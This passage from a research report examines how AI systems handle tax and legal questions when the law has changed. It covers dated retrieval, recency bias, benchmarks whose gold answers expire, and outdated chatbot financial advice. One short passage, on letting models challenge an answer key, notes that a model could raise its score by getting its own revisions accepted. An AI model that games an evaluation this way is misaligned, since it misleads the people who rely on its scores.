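| The right article in the version for the date | 99.1% | 94.7–100% |

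The first two rows are low because of how the researchers chose the questions. Before the test, they put each candidate question to the models four times without sources and dropped it if any answer gave the correct figure. This removed well-known figures such as the standard corporate tax rate. They also dropped questions whose answer still appeared in the current text, which left only one such question among the 209. The 3.0% therefore doesn't estimate how much tax law models can recall, and the 2.7% doesn't measure how often a system with only current law gives wrong answers in ordinary use.

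The questions also made retrieval easier than it would often be in practice. Each has a single, explicit date, and 175 of the 209 (83.7%) name the article. Lawyers often name it too, but a waiter who asks about tax on tips will not. There is some evidence that the system can manage without the article number, because it failed to find the right version for only two questions in the whole test and so must have found it for at least 32 of the 34 that didn't name the article. But that is a small sample, and the test covers a narrow set of taxes. Nearly half of the questions concern local business and housing taxes, and a single article accounts for 34 of the 209.

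Cymbler and colleagues did not test a model with web search, so their study can't show whether a versioned corpus works better than search. The French legislation service publishes old versions online, and a model with a search tool might have found many of these figures there.

Two of the three authors work at Talia, a Paris company that builds such tools, and the third works at the software company Databricks. They published the corpus, the questions and every model's answers, so anyone can recompute the scores. But the retrieval system behind the 98.3% is proprietary, so outsiders cannot rebuild it. The system's training material also included current versions of four of the tested articles, but none of the figures needed for the answers.

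The comparison between the second and fourth rows still holds. Only the version of the article differed between them, and accuracy rose from 2.7% to 99.1% with the right one. The models could read the articles, but failed when they had the wrong text. Model size made little difference. Google's Gemma 3 27B, a small open model, got nothing right alone and 95.2% with dated retrieval, while GPT-5.5 had the best unaided result at 12.0%. For a question that asks for one figure on one known date, a cheap model with the right version is a better choice than an expensive model without it.

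### Real judgments from Thailand

Both tests so far use questions designed so that the answer depends on the version of the law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) instead builds 1,670 cases from the rulings of three Thai courts, without requiring that the law had changed. Three AI judges mark each answer from 0 to 10 using the Thai bar examination's rubric, which rewards the reasoning as well as the verdict.

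In one case, a woman with social insurance died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the law then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model's answer granted the sister the money when it was given the current text, but matched the court's decision when it was given the earlier text.

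Thirteen open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) answered all the cases. They first received the sections the court had relied on, in either the current version or the version in force on the day of the decision. They then had to find the sections themselves with a search tool over one of the two versions of the statute book. The table shows how many points the older text added.

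| Law cited in the decision | Cases | Sections supplied | Model searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since | 487 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Amended since | 759 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Repealed since | 424 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

A quarter of a point out of ten is very small compared with the French result. One reason is that many amendments don't matter to the case. Of the 759 cases involving amended law, 428 involved a change to the rule, and using the current text lowered scores in those cases by 0.45 points. In the other 331, only the wording had changed, and scores didn't fall. Even a real change to the rule often didn't change the verdict. The models agreed with the court more often with the older text than with the current text, by 1.6 percentage points on amended law and 4.5 on repealed law.

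The models also had larger problems than getting the date right. The best of the thirteen scored 5.75 out of 10 even when given exactly the right sections. When the models had to search, they found the court's sections only 48% of the time with the dated collection, compared with 40% with the current one. Most of the French system's questions included the article number, which probably explains much of the difference between its results and these. Some of the weaker models hardly used the search tool, so a better collection could not help them.

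The gain was largest for the strongest models. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, which scored highest, gained 1.35 points on repealed law when it received the older sections and 1.51 when it searched for them. A wrong source hurts a good model more, because a weak model answers poorly even from the right text. Dated text may therefore help more as models improve.

### Which date the filter should use

Akarajaradwong and colleagues assume that the law in force on the day of the decision applies. But courts often apply the law in force when the events happened, which may be years earlier, so some of the texts the researchers count as correct in their test may be too recent.

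In 2021, China's new Civil Code replaced several older statutes, including the Contract Law and the Property Law. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. In half of them, the court still applied the older statutes. The researchers chose equal numbers of each kind, so the split doesn't show how common such cases are. A filter set to the date of the judgment would have removed the right statute in all 25,978 cases decided under the older statutes.

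Huang and colleagues gave nine models the facts and the claims, without retrieval, and had them name the provisions that apply and the version of each. The score for a case is

$$\frac{\text{provisions named in the right version}}{\text{provisions named by the model, the court or both}}$$

Suppose the court applied two provisions of the old Contract Law. A model scores one third if it names one of them correctly, gives the Civil Code's version of the other and adds an irrelevant provision.

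All nine models averaged above 70% when the Civil Code applied and below 25% when older law did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors, weighted by case, came from citing the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed. Missing knowledge doesn't explain this recency bias. When the models were shown a provision and asked which statute it came from, they identified it correctly 88% to 100% of the time. They also did well on questions about the rules that decide between old and new law.

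Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on older-law cases rose from about 14% to nearly 50% when it was given a short reminder to consider when the events took place and whether the law applies retroactively. With the same reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from about 2% to 11%. More reasoning time rarely helped without the reminder. These figures cover only older-law cases, so some of the gain could come from the models applying old statutes more often in general, which would cause new errors in cases under the Civil Code.

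In a versioned corpus, the step that picks the date needs as much testing as the filter. If a guarantee was signed in 2016 and a lawsuit was filed in 2023, a model can choose between the two dates, which a simple date pattern can't do. But the model needs an explicit instruction to choose, and it will still often be wrong.

Once the date is settled, it is better to look up the version in a database than to ask a model. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the name of a Chinese statute and a date and asked which version was in force. The best scores were about 60%. Extra reasoning hardly changed the scores, although it raised GPT-5.4 from 67% to 91% on the easier task of judging whether a given version was in force on a given day. Fan and colleagues found a similar limit when models recited Chinese statutes from memory. Every model did best on versions from 2021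 and 2022, close to its training cutoff, and worse on older and newer ones. Retraining on recent law would shift the best performance to later versions, but it might not help with disputes about earlier years.

### When the right documents are not enough

Each French question can be answered with one figure from one article. Tax advice usually also requires a calculation, so finding the right text solves much less of the problem.

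In *TaxReasoning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues tested 13 models on 940 questions they wrote, each requiring a calculation under current Chinese tax rules. The questions draw on 90 official documents, and each combines 2.8 clauses on average. The best model without sources, DeepSeek-R1, got 42% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 31% without sources and 57% with five documents from an ordinary retrieval system. It reached 60% when it could search again while working, and 64% when it received exactly the documents experts marked as relevant. On a sample of 50 questions, two accountants averaged 61% from memory, and two others who could consult any source averaged 82%.

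Even with the right documents, Gemini got more than a third of the questions wrong. The researchers examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's unaided errors and found that 29 involved choosing or applying the wrong tax concept, while 14 involved invented or outdated law. The right documents raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 42% to 62.5%, cutting its errors by about a third.

One example of outdated law concerns a relief that halves the tax on a sole trader's income up to a limit. The trader earned ¥2.4 million in 2024 and was also entitled to a ¥10,000 reduction for disability. DeepSeek-R1 used an outdated limit of ¥1 million instead of the current ¥2 million. It arrived at ¥141,000, less than half the correct amount.

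The gold answer for this example also seems to be wrong. It gives a total reduction of ¥324,750, but one step of the solution uses ¥6,000 for the disability reduction, while the question gives ¥10,000. With ¥10,000 throughout, the total is about ¥323,083. The test allows a difference of only 0.2%, so a model that calculated correctly would fail. The error may be only in the printed example.

*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test by researchers at Databricks, has 133 questions on US Treasury bulletins that span nearly a century and fill 89,000 pages. Leading models answered fewer than 5% correctly from learned knowledge and fewer than 12% with web access. When given the bulletins, they averaged 34.1%. This is one of the few direct comparisons between the web and a fixed collection, and the models did clearly better with the collection, though they still got most answers wrong. They had to read old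 scanned tables, find figures in several bulletins and calculate with them.

The Treasury often revises its figures in later publications. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes a successor test with 90 questions, one of which asks how fast spending on Medicare, the US health programme for older people, grew between 1990 and 1994. The correct answer uses the latest revised figure for each year. A filter that kept only what the Treasury had published by the end of 1990 would return the first estimate for that year and miss the correction. The tax rate for 1990, by contrast, does not normally change later, so a corpus that holds both laws and statistics needs separate rules for each.

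### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models in the German test and most in the French one. Later results on related tests are better, but far from perfect. OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 50% on OfficeQA Pro. On the successor test, four newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 37.5% with their developers' own software. The same four averaged 52.8% with Genie, which Databricks sells, and the best of them reached 60%. The improvement came from how the software prepared and searched the documents.

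The most recent results for law come from Thailand. Akarajaradwong and colleagues ranked 33 models on 500 of their cases, including Claude Fable 5.2 and models from the Gemini 4 and GPT-6.1 families. The best model scored 7.78 out of 10 when it had a tool to search the law in force on the decision date. The tool raised the scores of 27 models and lowered those of six. The researchers didn't also test these 33 models with the current text of the law, so the ranking can't show whether the newest models have become better at noticing that a law is too recent for the case.

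### How often the version matters

Neither the German nor the French study measures how often real users ask questions that depend on a changed rule. That share determines how much an improvement is worth. If a fraction *s* of questions depends on an earlier or recently amended version, and a better method raises accuracy on those questions from *a* to *b*, overall accuracy rises by

$$s\,(b - a)$$

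On the German amendments, ChatGPT-5.1 got 47% of outcomes right with web search and 83% with dated retrieval. Switching from web search to dated retrieval would raise overall accuracy by less than two percentage points if such questions make up 5% of what users ask, and by 18 points if they make up half.

Court decisions give a rough upper range for the share of questions where the applicable rule differs from the current one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite law that Parliament has since amended or repealed. The share was 67% for the Supreme Court and 23% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions begin in 2016. But the Supreme Court decisions go back to 1935, and fewer than a fifth of those from the 2020s cite law that has changed. Questions to a chatbot about this year's tax return are probably closer to the recent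 decisions, while auditors and litigators work more often with earlier years. A provider could estimate its own share by sampling users' questions, working out the applicable date for each and comparing the rule in force on that date with the current one.

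## Whether tests of accuracy can be kept current

The German, French and Thai comparisons all rely on gold answers, and so does a company that tests a system before updating it. When a gold answer goes out of date, the test marks the current rule wrong and the old rule correct. If this happens to enough gold answers, an outdated system will score higher than a current one, and a buyer who goes by scores will choose the outdated system.

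### How far five popular tests had aged

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues looked for outdated answers in the answer keys of five popular tests of general knowledge. They used a language model to pick out questions whose factual answers can change, and searched the web for the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. They also asked eight models these questions and compared each model's answers with both the answer keys and the current answers.

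Their three measures cover only the time-sensitive questions. Let *m* be the model's answer, *g* the gold answer, *c* the current answer and *N* the number of questions. The dataset drift score is the share of gold answers that differ from current facts:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\text{questions where } g \neq c}{N}$$

The evaluation misleading rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the current answer and the test marks it wrong:

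$$\text{misleading rate} = \frac{\text{questions where } m = c \text{ and } m \neq g}{N}$$

The temporal alignment gap is the model's accuracy against the world minus its accuracy against the answer key:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{questions where } m = c}{N} - \frac{\text{questions where } m = g}{N}$$

Take ten time-sensitive questions, four of which have expired gold answers.

| Gold answer | Model's answer | Questions | Right in the world | Right by the key |
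|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | Current | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Expired | Old | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Still valid | Correct | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Still valid | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Drift is 40% and the misleading rate is 30%. The model's accuracy is 80% against current facts and 60% against the answer key, a gap of 20 points. The gap is smaller than the misleading rate because the model's one outdated answer matched the key and was counted as correct.

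These two kinds of error can cancel out. On a test called TriviaQA, Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 28.7% against both the answer key and current facts, even though 11% of the model's answers were current but marked wrong, and another 11% were outdated but marked right.

The table shows the published drift for each test and the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

| Test | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Drift | Misleading rate | Right by the key | Right in the world |
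|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 19.9% | 44.2% | 51.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 17.1% | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 24.1% | 23.9% | 37.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 23.1% | 35.6% | 51.3% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 22.1% | 25.4% | 40.2% |

Outdated answers in a test can also change how models rank. On the time-sensitive part of Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B ranked third of eight models when scored against the test's answer key and last when scored against current facts, though the bottom four were within about a point of each other.

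A test's release date is a poor guide to the age of its facts. SelfAware came out in 2023, but many of its questions come from older collections. It gives China as the most populous country. The United Nations estimated that India overtook China in April 2023, so this answer was probably out of date before the test came out.

BoolQ has a further problem because it can supply a passage with each question. Without the passages, GPT-4o mini's answers matched current facts more often than they matched the answer key, by 4.4 points. With the passages, they matched the key more often, by 14.9 points. Answering from the passage is reasonable in a reading test, but the score then no longer measures whether the answer is true today.

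### Problems with the figures

The published drift scores range from 24% to 64%, and both ends of that range seem to be wrong. On BoolQ, GPT-4o mini matched current facts on 77.8% of the questions. The test marked some of these answers wrong, on 17.1% of all questions. On the remaining 60.7%, the model's answer matched both the current answer and the gold answer, so those gold answers were still current and drift was at most about 39%, not 64%.

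The reported drift for Natural Questions, 24%, is instead too low. GPT-4o mini gave the current answer but not the gold answer on 24.1% of the questions, and the gold answer but not the current one on 11.0%. The two answers must differ in all of these cases, so drift was at least 35%. Both doubtful drift figures are identical to another model's accuracy against current facts on the same two tests, which suggests a copying error. The other three drift figures, from 28% to 37%, fit the rest of the data to within about a percentage point.

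Those three are uncertain too, because the "current" answers came from an automated search. People checked 105 of these answers and found about 90% accurate. If every mistake made a valid gold answer look expired, SelfAware's true drift would be about 18% instead of 28%. Mistakes could also hide drift, because the model was instructed to accept evidence that wasn't the most recent, and to reject it for age only if it was more than ten years out of date.

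Some gold answers may have been wrong from the start. In their reply to peer reviewers, Jiang and colleagues cite a BoolQ question about whether people have to pay for ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The gold answer is yes, but viewers can now choose between a free version with adverts and a paid one. The researchers call the test's passage outdated, but it describes a paid service that let viewers watch without adverts, so a free version probably existed when the test came out.

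Errors of this kind are common in legal tests. *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a test of Portuguese law, reports that a practising lawyer reviewed 33 of its questions and found 4 wrong gold answers. The drift score counts these errors as expired answers, although adding a date to the question wouldn't fix them.

The eight models were small or old. Seven were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and all eight came out between July 2023 and September 2024. Expired answers would probably lower the scores of stronger models more. A model that always gives the current answer is marked wrong on every question whose listed answer has expired, so its misleading rate equals the drift. GPT-4o mini, the most accurate of the eight against current facts, had the highest misleading rate on four of the five tests.

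One peer reviewer objected that time-sensitive questions are only a small part of most of these tests. By the reviewer's calculation, 0.8% of all questions in TriviaQA and 8.8% in BoolQ have expired answers. (With drift of at most 39%, BoolQ's share would be no more than 5.4%.) The researchers replied that the errors arise only in time-sensitive questions, so they should be measured there. The reviewer's figure is better for judging a published score on a general test, but the drift score is more useful for a tax test, where almost every answer can change.

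### Replacing answers on a schedule

The most direct remedy is to keep checking the answer key. Vu and colleagues promised to update FreshQA, their set of 600 questions about changing facts, every week or on request. Their project page lists 35 versions dated between 26 February and 28 October 2024, and they invite readers to report answers that have changed.

Searching for current answers can be cheap. Jiang and colleagues spent $49.53 on 798 questions, or about six cents each. But one answer in ten was wrong, so a person would still have to check the results before using them as an answer key, and for tax law that person would need to be an expert.

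Updating a test's answer key makes scores from different dates hard to compare. A model that scored 70% in March and 66% in October may not have changed. To compare two models fairly, a tester has to run both against the same version of the key, but the older model may no longer be available. While Cymbler and colleagues were working on their French test, one of their models was withdrawn by every provider they could use, and they had to replace it with a newer one.

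Saving a model's answers is not enough, because a tester who grades answers from March against the October key will take off points for answers that were right when the model gave them. A better method is to store correct answers with dates, as a versioned corpus does with rules. For the 2025 US standard deduction, the key would list $15,000 for questions asked before 4 July 2025 and $15,750 for those asked from that day on. The tester could then grade every saved answer by the law in force on the day the model gave it.

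RealTime QA replaces the questions as well, with about 30 new ones a week drawn from the news. This keeps the test current and makes it unlikely that a model has seen the answers in training. But a lower score may only mean that that week's questions were harder, so a tester can safely compare only models that answered the same questions. A current test can also become too easy. AIMS's *RealTime QA*, a page by a Stanford laboratory, classes the test as saturated, which means that scores are too close to the maximum to tell good models apart.

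Software can do some of the updating if each question is stored with a database query that retrieves its answer. *CBench* (Orogat, Liu and El-Roby, 2021) describes a tool for testing systems that answer questions from large databases of facts. Before each test, the tool runs the stored queries on the current database and replaces the answer key with the results. A tax test could do the same with a versioned corpus by storing a query for the 2025 standard deduction instead of the amount.

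The queries need upkeep too. One test in the *CBench* collection has 408 questions, and 231 of them reuse the wording of an earlier edition with an updated query. Taking the gold answers from the corpus that the system uses is also risky. If the corpus still has an outdated figure of $15,000, the system's answer will match the gold answer, and the system will pass.

### Putting a date in the question

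A gold answer doesn't go out of date if the question fixes the date. The answer to "What is the standard rate of French corporate income tax?" needs regular checking, but the answer for accounting years that began in 2018 does not, unless Parliament changes the law retroactively. A question about the 2025 standard deduction needs to specify both the tax year and the date it is asked.

The German and French tests work this way, so a tester can use the same questions for years and compare the scores directly. Writing the questions takes care. Besides the questions on indexed figures, Cymbler and colleagues excluded eight of their 221 questions after a full review because each contained an error or didn't make sense for its date.

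Dated questions can still lose their purpose. Prior and colleagues wanted to test models on law they had not learned, so they wrote questions about recent amendments. A model trained in 2026 has probably been trained on text about those amendments, so a good score would no longer show that it can handle unfamiliar law, even though every gold answer is still right. Later models may also be trained on the published questions and answers themselves.

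Questions about past dates cannot show whether a system knows this month's law. A tax assistant therefore needs both a fixed set of dated questions to measure progress and a smaller set about current rules that someone checks regularly.

### Leaving out the law that changed

Some researchers avoid expired answers by deleting the affected questions. Prior and colleagues describe GerLayQA, a dataset by Büttner and Habernal that pairs about 21,000 real questions from a German legal forum with lawyers' answers. The raw material dates from 2004 to 2023, and Büttner and Habernal removed every question whose answer cited a statute that the legislature had since amended.

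Deleting outdated questions keeps a test consistent with current law, and testers can recalculate old scores on the remaining questions. But an outdated system does as well as a current one on rules that have never changed, so the test can't detect outdated knowledge or recency bias. Testers also have to keep deleting questions as more statutes change, which leaves a smaller test with a growing share of questions about stable parts of the law.

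Other legal tests keep questions whose answers may be outdated and warn users about them. *LEXam* (2025) takes its questions from 340 law exams, mostly on Swiss law, and acknowledges that later changes may have made some answers outdated. Its records on each question make it possible to find the affected ones, but a system for updating them was still only planned. *JBE-QA* (2025), based on the Japanese bar exam, also has no automatic updates and notes that the answers it marks as correct may stop matching the law.

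Exam questions have a simpler fix. The exam's date is usually known, so a tester could tell the model to answer under the law in force on that day. The old gold answer would then be valid again, and the question would also test whether the model can apply an earlier rule.

### Letting models challenge the key

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents a test whose answer key anyone may challenge with evidence. The test covers claims in long research reports written by AI systems. The key labels each claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, and gives the reasons.

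When a model disagrees with a label, it has to submit its own label with evidence. An auditor, who may be a human expert or another AI system, compares the two sets of reasons and changes the answer key if the model's case is stronger. The researchers save the result as a new version of the test before scoring the model.

There is good reason to doubt a fixed answer key. In one study, specialists with PhD-level training checked claims in their own fields, including some hidden test claims with known answers. Working alone, they labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. After four rounds of auditing proposals from AI systems, they labelled 90.9% correctly. The AI systems became stronger from round to round, so some of the gain may have come from better proposals rather than from the auditing.

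The study concerns mistaken labels, but its procedure also suits amended laws. A system that answers $15,750 could submit the July 2025 act as evidence against an answer key that lists $15,000. However, an audit begins only when a model disagrees with the key, so nobody challenges an old figure that the key and all the models under test share. A tax test would therefore also need someone to check the key whenever the legislature passes a relevant act.

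Revisions affect comparisons in the same way as scheduled updates, so each score has to be reported with the version of the test. Letting the model help revise the key also risks bias. A model that gets many of its proposals accepted will score better against the new key, which is fair only if the auditor was right to accept them.

### Retiring a test

Sometimes a test has too many faults to repair. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes criteria for withdrawing all or part of a test. These include scores near the maximum, leaked answers, many errors in the answer key and a task that no longer matters. The paper cites a review of MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, which found errors in 6.49% of all questions and in 57% of the virology questions it examined. A partial withdrawal could remove or repair the virology questions and keep the others.

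The list has no separate criterion for changes in the facts. The closest is "semantic drift", which covers changes in what a task or its labels mean. A test on tax law would need its own criterion, such as withdrawing a question on the day a new act changes its answer.

Under one proposal, whoever withdraws a test publishes a report giving the reasons, the parts of the test that remain valid, a suggested replacement and advice on how to read past scores. Readers should assume that any score a model's developer reported before a test changed refers to the earlier version. Withdrawing a test ends its series of scores, but testers can link the old test to its replacement by running several models on both.

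Test writers and AI companies have reasons to resist withdrawing a test. A company may have based its claims on the old scores, and researchers may want to protect work that others still cite. Jiang and colleagues counted 3,521 citations in 2024 for four of their five tests. San Joaquin and colleagues therefore want government agencies and industry bodies to be able to withdraw tests too, with a right of appeal for the test writers.

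### Whether an AI system can grade answers on old law

A test with a perfect answer key can still give wrong marks if the grader doesn't follow the key. Many researchers use a language model as the grader because answers to legal questions can be worded in many ways. Cymbler and colleagues object that such a grader shares the bias it is supposed to detect. If it was trained mainly on current law, it may accept a fluent answer that gives today's figure for a past year.

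Instead, they match article numbers and figures by fixed rules, allowing for differences in format and small discrepancies in the figures. Anyone who disputes a mark can look up the old text of the article.

Prior and colleagues used an AI grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and checked it against a legal expert. The expert scored 192 answers to 48 questions independently. The researchers report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

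$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.75 overall, which corresponds to agreement on 87.5% of the answers if chance alone would produce agreement on half.

The overall figure combines very different levels of agreement. Kappa was 0.86 for the case's outcome but only 0.55 for whether the answer cited the right provisions. It was 0.82 for questions about recent amendments and 0.70 for those about an earlier version of one provision. It was at least 0.73 for answers written with dated retrieval, and between 0.59 and 0.64 for those written from memory or with web search.

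The grader was therefore least reliable where outdated answers are most likely, as Cymbler and colleagues would predict. But those answers may also be harder for people to grade. The study used only one expert, so it can't show how often two lawyers would have disagreed. It also reports no separate kappa for whether the answer applied the right version of the law, which is the criterion in dispute.

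A more direct test is to change the answer key and see whether the grader follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging Against the Reference* with 13 graders on questions from four collections, including FreshQA. They replaced each answer in the key with a false one, chosen either at random from answers of the same type or for its plausibility. A grader that follows its instructions should accept an answer that matches the new key, even though it is false. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on FreshQA.

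| Grader | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.4 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 3.8 | none |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The graders mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the new key. On one of the other collections, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared when the new key contained the answer the grader had learned, so the cause was a conflict with learned knowledge, not an inability to compare two answers. The losses were largest on a set of science questions, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 48.7 points with random replacements. Scientific facts are stable, and graders have learned them well. A grader might likewise have particular trouble accepting a new legal limit if the old one had stood for many years.

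These results support Cymbler and colleagues' objection for older graders, but much less for newer ones. Lee and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation, yet GPT-5 lost less than three points on all four collections. An amended tax figure also resembles a plausible replacement more than a random one. Lee and colleagues did not test the Gemini model that graded the German answers, so anyone relying on it should repeat the experiment with old and new versions of a statute.

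Fixed matching can check an article number, an amount or a date, but not whether the reasoning is sound or whether the answer mentions an exception. It also accepts the right figure anywhere in the text, so an answer that wrongly gives 25% as the rate for 2018 would pass if it mentioned the correct 33⅓% as an earlier rate. Checking the article number adds little, because most of the French questions contain it. Models without sources earned about half of the available points on average, although only 3% of their answers had both the article and the figure right.

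Neither a matching program nor an AI grader corrects an expired gold answer. A matching program applies the old figure every time, so a person who reviews the failures can find the pattern. An AI grader with newer knowledge may sometimes accept the current answer and so score the model correctly. But that knowledge may also lead the grader to reject a correct answer about an earlier year.

Some legal rules can be used to test models without an AI grader or a written gold answer. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) has models turn a rule into a short program, runs the program on real cases and compares the results with independent records. One test uses the German rules on how many operations of a certain kind a hospital must perform. For complex pancreatic surgery, the minimum was 10 in 2022 and 2023, and 15 in 2024.

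The German results show how much one program can affect such a test. Programs written without any legal text had the highest average accuracy, 0.848, but only after the researchers generated a replacement for one that had failed to load. Counting the failed program as wrong lowers the average to 0.774, the worst of the three conditions. The test also couldn't show whether retrieving the earlier version of the rules helps, because the current version still lists the minimums for earlier years, so a model given the current text had the old figures too.

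## What outdated advice costs people, and who is liable

There is no good estimate of how much money people lose by following outdated AI answers. PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following financial advice from a chatbot. That figure covers bad advice of every kind, and it comes from Pearl.com, a professional services platform with a commercial interest in the result.

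It is clearer who bears the loss, and in most cases it is the person who acted on the answer.

### The Which? tests

In September 2025, Which? put 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. Researchers used a British internet address and a clean browser each time. Which? experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility (for example, whether it told people to see a professional). Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared for only 28 of the questions, so the experts marked 228 answers.

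In 2026 Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 common personal finance questions. It marked each answer out of 20 on five similar criteria, which now included honesty.

| Tool | Overall, 2025 | Overall, 2026 | Accuracy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
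| Meta AI | 55% | not tested | not tested |

The 2026 questions were all about money and the criteria had changed, so Perplexity's fall from first place to joint last doesn't mean that it got worse. The scores are also average marks, so a score of 58% for accuracy doesn't mean that 42% of the answers were wrong.

Only some of the errors that Which? describes are outdated answers.

| Error | Year | Tools | Likely cause |
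|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting capital gains tax rates that ended in October 2024 | 2026 | Copilot, AI Overviews | Outdated |
| Sending people with lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists | 2026 | ChatGPT | Outdated |
| Advising on how to invest a £25,000 ISA allowance | 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot | False premise in the question |
| Recommending a savings product that doesn't exist | 2026 | ChatGPT | Invented |
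| Giving American insurance practice on existing medical conditions | 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini | Wrong country |
| Saying that customers can leave any slow broadband contract without a penalty | 2025 | AI Overviews, Meta AI | Missed condition, because only some providers have signed the code |

Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*, explains that the researchers put a deliberate mistake or garbled wording into one question in each section. The ISA question gave the yearly allowance for this tax-free savings account as £25,000, when the most a person could pay in was £20,000. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure. The allowance has never been £25,000, so the two tools that missed the mistake were not repeating an old rule. The result still matters when laws change, because users often remember an old rule and put it in their question.

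Google objected that the 15 questions in the 2026 test were not a representative sample. OpenAI said that its own tests with search switched on gave different results, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for a licensed financial adviser. Microsoft similarly said that Copilot is no substitute for professional advice, and encouraged people to verify its answers. Perplexity didn't respond in 2025 or 2026, and Meta didn't comment in 2025.

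Two tools that draw on the web quoted tax rates that had ended more than a year earlier. A small sample doesn't explain those errors, though Google is right that 15 questions can't establish an error rate.

Some people notice when a chatbot's advice is outdated. The Guardian's *UK consumers warned over AI chatbots giving inaccurate financial advice* (2025) quotes Kathryn Boyd, who runs a fashion business in Ireland and asked ChatGPT about tax on her self-employed income. ChatGPT used out-of-date tax details, and she had to correct it at least three times. She already knew the rules but worried about people who didn't.

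### What an old capital gains rate costs

On 30 October 2024 the UK government raised capital gains tax on shares and most other assets from 10% to 18% for gains within the basic-rate income tax band, and from 20% to 24% for gains above it. Suppose a higher-rate taxpayer sold shares in June 2025 at a gain of £53,000. The first £3,000 is exempt, which leaves £50,000 to tax.

| | At the old 20% | At the current 24% |
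|---|---|---|
| Tax on £50,000 | £10,000 | £12,000 |

A taxpayer who relies on the old rate will pay £2,000 too little by the deadline of 31 January 2027. They owed that £2,000 anyway, so the outdated answer costs them any penalty and the interest that HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, adds. For a careless mistake, HMRC can charge a penalty of up to 30% of the unpaid tax, here £600, though it can reduce this to nothing if the taxpayer reports the mistake unprompted. It also charges interest at four percentage points above the Bank of England's rate. At 8%, a year's delay would add £160.

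The 2024–25 tax year is harder because both sets of rates apply, depending on the date of sale. HMRC's own online return for that year did not apply the new rates automatically. HMRC published a separate calculator for people who sold on or after 30 October.

An outdated answer can cost much more when someone spends money because of it. Until the end of 2025, American homeowners could claim a tax credit for 30% of the cost of solar panels. The credit was due to continue into the 2030s, but the July 2025 act ended it for installations completed after 31 December 2025. A homeowner who relies on an older answer and has a $25,000 system installed in March 2026 expects $7,500 back and gets nothing. The shareholder would have owed the £2,000 anyway, but the homeowner might not have bought the panels if the answer had been correct.

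### Cases about wrong answers

None of the best-known legal cases about wrong AI answers was decided on the basis of a tax or financial rule that had been replaced. Less prominent cases may exist, and people usually settle tax disputes without a public judgment. The well-known incidents had other causes, or causes that nobody established.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out refunds for trips already taken. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline later refused to reduce the fare.

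In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which decides small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because of what its chatbot had told a customer. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, with no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

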